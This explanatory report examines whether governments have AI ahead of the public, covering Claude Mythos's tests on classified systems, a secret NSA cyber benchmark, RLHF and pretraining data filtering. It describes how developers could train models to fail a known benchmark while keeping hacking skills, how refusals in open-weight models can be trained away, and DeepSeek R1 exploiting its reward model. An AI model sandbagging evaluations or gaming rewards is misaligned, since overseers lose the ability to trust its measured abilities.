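No named official seems to have described an agency having its own model generations ahead of the public ones, and no leaked document is known to mention one. The idea that such a model exists usually rests on analogy with earlier secrets. The United States kept stealth aircraft and spy satellites secret for years, and the designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years before public researchers did.

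The best evidence of an early lead is much more modest. Bajak reports that in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, a contractor called Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarise evidence about Chinese fentanyl trafficking for American agencies. The operation found twice as many companies in the trade as human analysts had found alone. But the agencies were early users of a technique that outsiders were also developing. The data was not classified, the firm was private, and OpenAI published GPT-2, a text-generating model, in the same year.

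Agencies' purchases since then also count against the claim. Osiris, a CIA tool that thousands of analysts were using in 2024, runs on several companies' models. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's technology chief, said the agency was trying all the major models without committing to any, partly because they kept overtaking each other. A senior Pentagon official conceded in February 2026 that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. It would have been much less disruptive if the military had had something better in reserve. The June memorandum also directs agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology.

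None of this rules out a programme so secret that the people buying commercial models don't know about it. Mulchandani would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks, and Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex with further "special initiatives".

Computing power is a harder test for the claim. Venado was the 19th-fastest known supercomputer in the world in August 2025 and has 2,560 of NVIDIA's combined processors. Each can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. If training used 40 percent of that, the whole machine would do about 10¹⁸ a second. On Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so training it on Venado would take

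2 × 10²⁵ / 10¹⁸ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds,

or nearly eight months with no other work on the machine. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take almost 16 years. A secret model generations ahead would presumably need either far more computing power than that or a method that makes most of it unnecessary. The first would require a very large data centre that nobody has noticed. The second is possible, but the agency would have had to find it with far fewer experiments than the companies run.

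The claim would be more credible if outsiders found a large order of chips or a large electricity supply with no known customer, or noticed leading researchers leaving companies for an agency and ceasing to publish. A leaked evaluation comparing the secret model with public ones could also support it, as could an operation that depended on an ability no public model had, just as Flame's forged certificate revealed unpublished cryptanalysis. The evidence against it from computing power could also weaken, since the June memorandum orders new high-security facilities for running future AI systems at scale, and some machines that run models can also train them.

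A narrower version of the claim is quite plausible. An agency could well own a model that beats every public one at a task where it has most of the data, even if the model is not ahead at anything else. One such task is answering questions from satellite and ground-level images. In December 2023 the NGA asked companies to propose a new type of generative model for this, because existing models "don't understand the basics of geography", as its innovation director put it.

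### Open-weight models in China's armed forces

Open-weight models also help secret programmes in other countries. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta said its terms forbade military use, but it had no way to enforce them on people who had already downloaded the model.

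ChatBIT is weak evidence of a capable military system. Its developers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, did not explain how they measured its performance and did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Their paper appeared in June 2024, when Llama models of that size were between 11 and 16 months old, so the developers were no quicker than Microsoft had been with GPT-4. Days after the Reuters report, Meta gave American national-security agencies permission to use Llama.

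DeepSeek's models seem to have spread faster. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that an army hospital had installed a version of R1 on its own servers in February, within weeks of R1's release, though a hospital server is much easier to approve than a weapons network. That June an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records of the army and related bodies mentioned it more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify this.

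Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think-tank, told The Economist that there "remains a huge gap in our understanding" of how far China has put DeepSeek to military use. He suspected that Chinese users face fewer guardrails and might get useful results sooner. Senator Mark Warner of the Senate Intelligence Committee thought that American agencies had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress.

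An open-weight model removes two of the causes of the adoption lag, the contract with the developer and the guarded delivery, but the military still needs machines and approval. If Chinese units can install a new open-weight model within a month or two, and such models are four to six months behind the frontier, the units would have the equivalent of a frontier model five to eight months old. Los Alamos got its frontier model after 4.4 months. These figures are too rough to rank the two countries, but they show how a state with slightly weaker models could nearly make up the difference by adopting them faster.

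Openness clearly mattered for Llama, since a Chinese military laboratory could hardly have bought a proprietary American model. It matters less for DeepSeek, because the Chinese government could presumably have obtained a Chinese company's models anyway. The Pentagon can also use open-weight models, since several of its eight suppliers, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA, have released them.

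## Claude Mythos and the classified test for frontier models, 2026

Because of adoption lag, agencies usually get a model after the public does, but an agency had Claude Mythos Preview first. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared the model with large technology companies and other selected partners so that they could repair important software first.

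The NSA was using Mythos by 19 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had blacklisted Anthropic. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI. The public had to wait until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of a newer model, Mythos 5. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 itself restricted.

At first Fable 5 was available for only three days. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all its customers, but said the security concern did not justify the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's decision "entirely arbitrary". Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), and the government responded by using export-control law,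 without a formal test or agreed threshold.

The order also disrupted the government's own work. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, and that the administration had lifted the restrictions by late August. Unlike an agency that had trained its own model, the NSA had been ahead of the public only because a company let it use one, and another part of the government could end that arrangement at any time.

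### The test on classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it had taken hours, not weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. The model was presumably Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 was two days old.

An unnamed official gave a weaker version twelve days later in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time.

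The difference matters because a vulnerability is only a fault that might let an intruder in. To exploit it, an attacker has to reach the faulty program, write an attack that works on it and get past any other defences, often by combining several faults. On an air-gapped network, the attacker must first get inside. Neither account specifies where the model started, whether the testers gave it the programs' source code, or whether the systems' owners already knew of the faults.

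Warner was repeating what a general had told him, and the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it is easily lost in a secondhand account. The official had a reason to play down the damage. The two accounts may both be true, because the official spoke only about the first hours and the model could have exploited the flaws later. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The safest conclusion, which both accounts support, is that Mythos quickly found flaws in systems that the government protects with great care.

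If Warner's version is right, the people defending those systems probably had no tool as good as Mythos, or had one but had not used it on their own networks. Otherwise they would have found the flaws and fixed them. The official's version implies much less. Large computer systems nearly always contain unknown flaws, and a new search method will probably find some of them. To show that Anthropic was ahead, one would need to know how many flaws Mythos found that the agency's own tools had missed.

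The NSA seems to have made such a comparison, but the results are not public. Claw Times, a minor site relaying a Bloomberg report of 30 April, describes the agency as benchmarking Mythos against its internal tools and quotes officials as "impressed by its speed and efficiency".

Neither version of the test compares Mythos with the NSA's methods of attack. An agency can be very good at breaking into foreign networks while its own government's networks, which many offices run and some neglect, remain highly vulnerable. The NSA's behaviour is somewhat more informative. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and was assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In August Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said, "We want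 access to all the models". An agency with a far better model of its own would have less use for these, though it would still want to know what attackers could do with them. Most likely, the NSA had no general model in the spring of 2026 that found flaws as quickly as Mythos. The test provides almost no evidence about whether the NSA's specialists still had better methods.

Anthropic's own lead may also have been small. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift its order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. The letter is not neutral evidence, because the signatories' case for lifting the order was stronger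 if attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere. It is also compatible with Mythos having been well ahead in April. By August, Defense One was describing "a growing family of models with similar capabilities" from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Open-weight models were further behind, by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests.

### How long companies withhold models

The time from a withheld model's announcement to the release of a public equivalent is a rough measure of the gap inside a company. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training and Fable's release, which would mean that only Anthropic's staff had the model for about 51 days before the announcement. The company was therefore ahead of its partners and the NSA, who were ahead of the public.

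| Withheld model | Announced | Public equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 2.1 months |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | at most 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's model behind the October manuscripts | September 2026 | none by 6 October 2026 | not yet known |

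At the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, 63 days correspond to about 2 points and 114 days to about 4. These figures may understate Mythos's lead, because its main advance was in one field. Fable 5 also does not fully close the gap, because its users get a limited version, while the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 remained available only to selected customers. Part of the difference therefore comes from safeguards and cannot be measured in months.

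The olympiad model is harder to date. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also said it would not release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months. In November DeepSeek published an open-weight model that also solved five. The comparison slightly favours DeepSeek, because the problems were new when OpenAI's model attempted them and had been online for four months when DeepSeek reported its score.

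On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In September it had made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, based on the same model's work. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Outsiders can therefore confirm some of what a withheld model can do without using it, although they can't tell how often it failed. A classified programme could in principle prove a lead in mathematics in the same way and keep its methods secret, but none has done so.

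The government influenced at least one of these delays. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under pressure from the administration. The model reached the public in July and ordinary federal customers in August, so most civil servants got it after the public even though the government had helped to choose the first users.

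### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump had signed an executive order on such early access on 2 June, three weeks before the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. The text, published in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that protects civilian government networks) 60 days to design two things. One is a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities of AI models. The other is a voluntary framework for developers, which works as follows:

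1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, by whether the model passes a threshold on the classified benchmark.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to any other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
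3. The developer and the government together choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, so the government could be much more than 30 days ahead of the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order covers only cyber abilities, and it rules out interpreting any of this as a mandatory licensing requirement for new models.

NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order added a secret test and put an intelligence agency, the NSA, in charge of the result. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that the agency may or may not tell them the outcome. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute,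 a think-tank, objected to a label that depends on a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

A 30-day head start is a small capability advantage, but it would be a clear change for agencies used to getting models after the public. How they may use the model is also unclear. The order's rules on confidentiality, use and intellectual property could limit the NSA to testing. Defense One points out that "access" might mean anything from using a company's own service to running the model inside a government network.

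Thirty days may be too short even for testing. If the benchmark's questions are classified, the NSA can hardly send them to a company's ordinary servers, where staff could read them. It would need a copy of the model on a secure machine, and even Los Alamos, which had signed its agreement in advance, waited at least two weeks for o3. The Congressional Research Service also lists the length of the review among the scheme's possible gaps, along with developers who decline to take part and a definition that covers too few models. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

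### The framework that nobody published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, though an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people who said there was no plan to publish the framework and only participating companies would see the details.

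The testing programme was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, British agencies could lose their early access to Mythos. The White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models. This exclusion is understandable because the government can usually test those models after release, but by then nobody can withdraw them.

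Freedom-of-information requests are unlikely to help much. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that they cannot be used to obtain the benchmark's criteria or results. American law exempts classified records from such requests. The framework is not classified, so officials would need another ground for withholding it, perhaps the exemption for companies' confidential business information.

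Secrecy may have spread to tests that used to be public. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo relayed the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and Senator Ted Budd wrote to the government about it in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). The pause was apparently neither complete nor permanent, because CAISI's findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out later. An American agency can publish reports on Chinese models more easily than reports on American companies' unreleased models.

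No public evidence shows that the pre-release programme is working yet. Kosiba would not say in August whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. But companies and agencies were exchanging secrets by the end of the year. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies did not name the systems, and that neither they nor the companies saw an immediate and widespread threat.

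The arrangement resembles the silence that IBM and the NSA kept about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, except that an AI model apparently helped make the discoveries and several companies may know about them. The discoveries don't show that the companies are now ahead of the NSA in codebreaking, its oldest speciality, because the agency would have had every reason not to mention these weaknesses if it already knew of them.

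### The case for a secret benchmark

Public tests become less reliable once models have been trained on them. SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests on which DeepSeek compared R1 with o1, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes the project's own tests. The bugs and their fixes are on the public web, so they easily end up in training data. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. Frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, so a high score could reflect memorisation as well as skill, and outsiders could not tell how much of each.

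Keeping the questions secret matters more when the result triggers government scrutiny. Developers want a high score on most benchmarks, but some would prefer a low one here. If they knew the questions, they could train a model to fail or refuse exactly those and leave its other hacking skills intact. To get a low score without knowing the questions, a developer has to make the model refuse hacking requests in general, which is presumably what the government wants.

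A cyber test can also help attackers directly, because a realistic one contains vulnerable systems, a record of how to break into them, and perhaps flaws that nobody has fixed. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Swire would share this kind of information only with selected people. The test can also stay secret for a long time, because a developer submits a new frontier model only a few times a year and never needs to see the questions.

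The suspension of Fable 5 is another argument for having a benchmark, even a secret one. In June the government removed the model from the market after one report of a jailbreak, without having set a threshold for doing so. A secret test would at least require officials to apply a standard they had set in advance, although outsiders could not confirm that they did.

### The case against it

OpenAI's audit also supports the case for public benchmarks. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark. People had already checked these problems by hand for the Verified set, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, a year and a half before the audit. Because the problems and tests were public, any developer with a puzzling score could investigate. If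 the NSA's benchmark has similar faults, far fewer people could notice them.

SKYNET's self-chosen scores and MSTAR both give reason to worry. Outsiders could find the flaw in MSTAR only because some of the images were public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related complaint that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch mistakes.

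Chance alone could produce some wrong decisions. Suppose the benchmark had 70 tasks, like AISI's set of short cyber tasks, and the threshold were half of them (an invented figure). A model that would solve 45 percent of such tasks in the long run would reach the threshold nearly one time in four. A developer that knew the test's size and its own score could ask for a second run. Under the order, the government shares assessments only "as appropriate", and even then they may not reach the right people. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* points out that most of the laboratories' staff lack security clearances.

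Smaller developers are worse off than large ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft of the framework and could plan around it, while a company that the White House did not invite cannot tell whether its next model will count as covered. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says such companies could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. The "trusted partners" also get the best models early, so critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, warn that Washington may be deciding who gets a head start. The government might favour its friends, which is a plausible worry given its treatment of Anthropic. It could address these problems by publishing its rules for choosing partners and its procedure for appeals, which contain nothing that would help a hacker, without publishing the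 test questions.

Secrecy also hurts research, because a whole field cannot learn from secret results as it did from NIST's speech tests. If the best measurements of AI hacking are classified, university researchers and smaller security firms will have to work from weaker ones, and the public will find it harder to judge claims like Warner's.

### Held-out tests as a middle course

A held-out test keeps only its questions secret, which preserves most of the benefits of secrecy and avoids most of its drawbacks. NIST has run such tests with speech recordings, and the organizers of xView did so with satellite images. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST started a more general programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data reserved for the purpose.

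The government could publish the number and types of tasks in its test of cyber abilities, a few examples and the passing mark. Attackers would learn little from these, and a small developer could build a practice version to estimate how its model would do. Once software makers had fixed the flaws used in a task, the government could retire the task and publish it in full. Outsiders could then check it for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, although this would be too late for the models already tested.

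The compromise has drawbacks. A published passing mark lets a developer aim just below it, and somebody has to keep writing new tasks. While a task is in use, outsiders still have to take its quality on trust. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their staff have the necessary clearances, and the centres take no money from the developers whose models they would judge. But the centres depend on Defense Department contracts, so they would probably be better at finding technical errors in the NSA's test than at resisting a decision the agency badly wanted.

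## Published safety research: human feedback and filtered training data

Much safety research looks for ways to change what a model can do. Bostrom thought publishing such techniques was unambiguously good, provided they did not also make models more capable. One published technique, training on human feedback, began as safety research and made commercial chatbots much more useful. Another, filtering hazardous text out of the training data, deliberately removes an ability from civilian models, but a classified programme could choose not to filter.

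### Training on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. If its designers settle for a rough formula, the robot may learn to score well without doing what they wanted. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this with the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from people's. Work on that problem is called alignment research. Their method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

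1. People compare two short samples of the system's behaviour and choose the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score samples so that the scores predict people's choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to earn high scores from the reward model.

In the second step, if the two samples have total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

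exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)].

If two options score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will choose the first. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers this prediction to 71 percent and keeps any prediction from exceeding 95 percent.

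The steps run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour as the system changes. Without this continued feedback, the system can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, as DeepSeek's R1 later did with the model that scored its helpfulness.

The first experiments used video games and simulated robots. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds for each comparison. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of their own feedback, although nobody knew how to specify a backflip with a formula. People judged less than 1 percent of the system's behaviour. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from people's preferences, so the main advance was reducing the amount of human feedback enough to make the method practical for complex tasks.

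OpenAI later used human feedback to train language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

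GPT-3 had learned to continue web text, so it often failed to do what a user asked even when it had the ability. People's preference for the small model therefore doesn't show that it knew more than GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size. Giving the original GPT-3 a few worked examples with each request also removed some of the difference without any training, and people then preferred InstructGPT only 71 percent of the time. Still, a company sells answers that people like, and RLHF improved those far more cheaply than building a model a hundred times larger would have.

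### The dispute over human feedback

OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Eight weeks later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method against people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good.

He argued that researchers needed a basic solution before they could study harder problems, such as how people can supervise a system whose work they can't easily check. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. Several of the more ambitious proposals for alignment use the same components, so those had to work first.

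Christiano thought that RLHF made little difference to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that withholding the method would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making later change more abrupt. He was judging his own work and called his figures wild guesses.

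The main critic in the online discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. No other company working mainly on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI.

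The first claim is too strong, because the model underneath ChatGPT had also improved. Christiano gave more weight to ChatGPT's free, simple chat interface and to most people not having noticed the progress since GPT-3. He had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained to imitate answers that people rated highly and the other trained with RLHF. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things too.

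Comparing average quality may miss part of RLHF's commercial value. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the critic took this as evidence that RLHF made chatbots fit to sell. Others thought Microsoft had done a poor job. The critic's explanation is still plausible, because a large company can lose more from a few terrible answers than it gains from slightly better ordinary ones. If so, RLHF helped commercial AI partly by making models safer.

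Their estimates were closer than the argument suggests. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought eight to sixteen weeks, and attributed at least half of that delay to RLHF, which makes four weeks or more. Neither could measure this. But even the critic's highest figure is under four months, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones.

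The dispute was about whether to do the research at all. Keeping it secret would have made less difference than not doing it, because DeepMind and Anthropic would have known the method without reading about it. DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models, moved to DeepMind, which used the method for its Sparrow chatbot in 2022. Publication probably mattered more to laboratories without such connections, including the Chinese ones that now lead in open-weight models.

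A classified programme had more than five years to use the 2017 paper before ChatGPT appeared. But to build a similar chatbot, it would also have needed a language model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI didn't announce until 2020.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

RLHF can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it does not remove the underlying knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually remove its refusals with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving hazardous material out of a model's training data would make the model harder to misuse. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

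The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4 percent of the main training data. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. It used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for the whole training run. In the final part of training, which used more specialized text, it put back almost half of what the first stage had flagged.

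O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, all on the same amount of text. Some were trained on all the data, others on data with no flagged documents, and a third group on data whose specialized text had gone through the second filtering stage. The researchers then tested the models with a public set of biology questions. The questions are not dangerous in themselves, but a model that can answer them is more likely to have dangerous knowledge.

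A model could get 46 percent on the public test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The team therefore made two harder versions, one without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and one in which the model never saw the options side by side.

Researchers at Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. The researchers scored every document with a small language model and removed those above a threshold.

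| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard test, unfiltered model | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| Hazard test, filtered model | about 25% | 30.8% |
| Score from guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the score above guessing that filtering removed | nearly all | a third |
| Effect on other abilities | no loss observed | no significant loss |

The first column gives results from the version without side-by-side options. On the other harder version, filtering lowered the score but worked less well than a method applied after pre-training. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien calls Anthropic's results similar to his own. Both teams found that filtering works, but they used different models and questions, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. The unfiltered models were also weak, scoring only about 9 to 11 points above guessing. These experiments don't show how completely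 a filter would work on a frontier model, which might piece together missing facts from harmless ones.

Filtering seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, although they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that left chemistry, biology, code and prose almost unaffected. Their results for mathematics were noisier, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

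Anthropic's experiment also shows that a filter can do well on test documents but poorly on real training data. Chen and colleagues compared several filters on artificial documents, and the best was a large model that judged each document by written instructions. But when they used it to double-check the smaller model's choices on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

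The missing knowledge was hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, but the models remained well behind the unfiltered one. The team doesn't consider this a large amount of training, and thinks an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text. A government would find such text more easily.

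Filtering training data does not stop a model from using a document that someone gives it. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour, since other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while rude or obliging behaviour does not depend on any particular knowledge.

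### What a classified user would gain or lose

Companies already sell governments models with fewer refusals. They can't restore knowledge filtered out of the training data in the same way, because the model never learned it. An agency that buys a filtered model therefore gets the same gaps in knowledge as every other customer. This could be a nuisance for its biodefence staff, who have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous organisms.

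The agency could avoid the gap entirely by pre-training its own model on unfiltered text, but this would cost as much as pre-training any other model of that size. Retrieval would be much cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. A classified programme is well suited to this because it already has to control who reads which documents. Its advantage over civilian users would be narrow and would hardly affect a general score such as the ECI.

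Outsiders don't know how many civilian models have this gap. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, told Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies avoid discussing pre-training because of competition and copyright. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model. Chen and colleagues describe experiments, not a model that Anthropic sells.

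Classified users also benefit from published safety research when they run a commercial chatbot. GPT-4, which Microsoft put on an air-gapped network in 2024, had been trained with RLHF. To apply RLHF to its own secret work, an agency would need people with clearances to compare the model's answers. Comparing two intelligence summaries takes much longer than comparing two clips of a simulated robot, so the work would probably be slow and expensive, like producing GCHQ's transcripts.

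Governments also contribute to this research. AISI, a government body, helped write *Deep Ignorance*. The team published its code and models but withheld the text that the filter had removed, because it would help someone trying to undo the filter. Applying Swire's model would lead to much the same decision, since the method mostly helps defenders and the removed text mostly helps attackers.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

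If publishing safety research is good only when it doesn't also advance capabilities, researchers need a way to tell when it does. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores were closely correlated with both capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore make a model larger and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

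The correlation doesn't prove that safety research makes models more capable, because a stronger model may give fewer false answers simply by knowing more. But it does make a high score on such a benchmark poor evidence of safety work. An agency that used these benchmarks to check a new model could mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

*Safetywashing* proposes that safety research should pursue goals that are measurably separable from general capability. Hazardous knowledge normally increases with ability, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave the same questions to other companies' models. On one of the harder versions, their unfiltered model scored 43 percent and Meta's more capable Llama 3.1 8B scored 65 percent. Filtering does well by the *Safetywashing* standard because it lowered the hazard score and left general ability roughly unchanged. RLHF is harder to classify,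 because people's preferences favour both harmlessness and usefulness.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, chose not to risk spillover. In November 2018, its *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

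Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation. It makes computing more reliable but no faster, so a similar safety discovery would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't classify a picture by itself, but it helped researchers invent the machine-learning methods that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a new idea would be.

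Soares also expected secrecy to make the research go faster. MIRI's researchers reported that they avoided some ideas because they worried about where those ideas might lead, and that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. They would also spend less time explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders. Soares listed substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty recruiting staff and raising money, but predicted that the research would be significantly faster overall.

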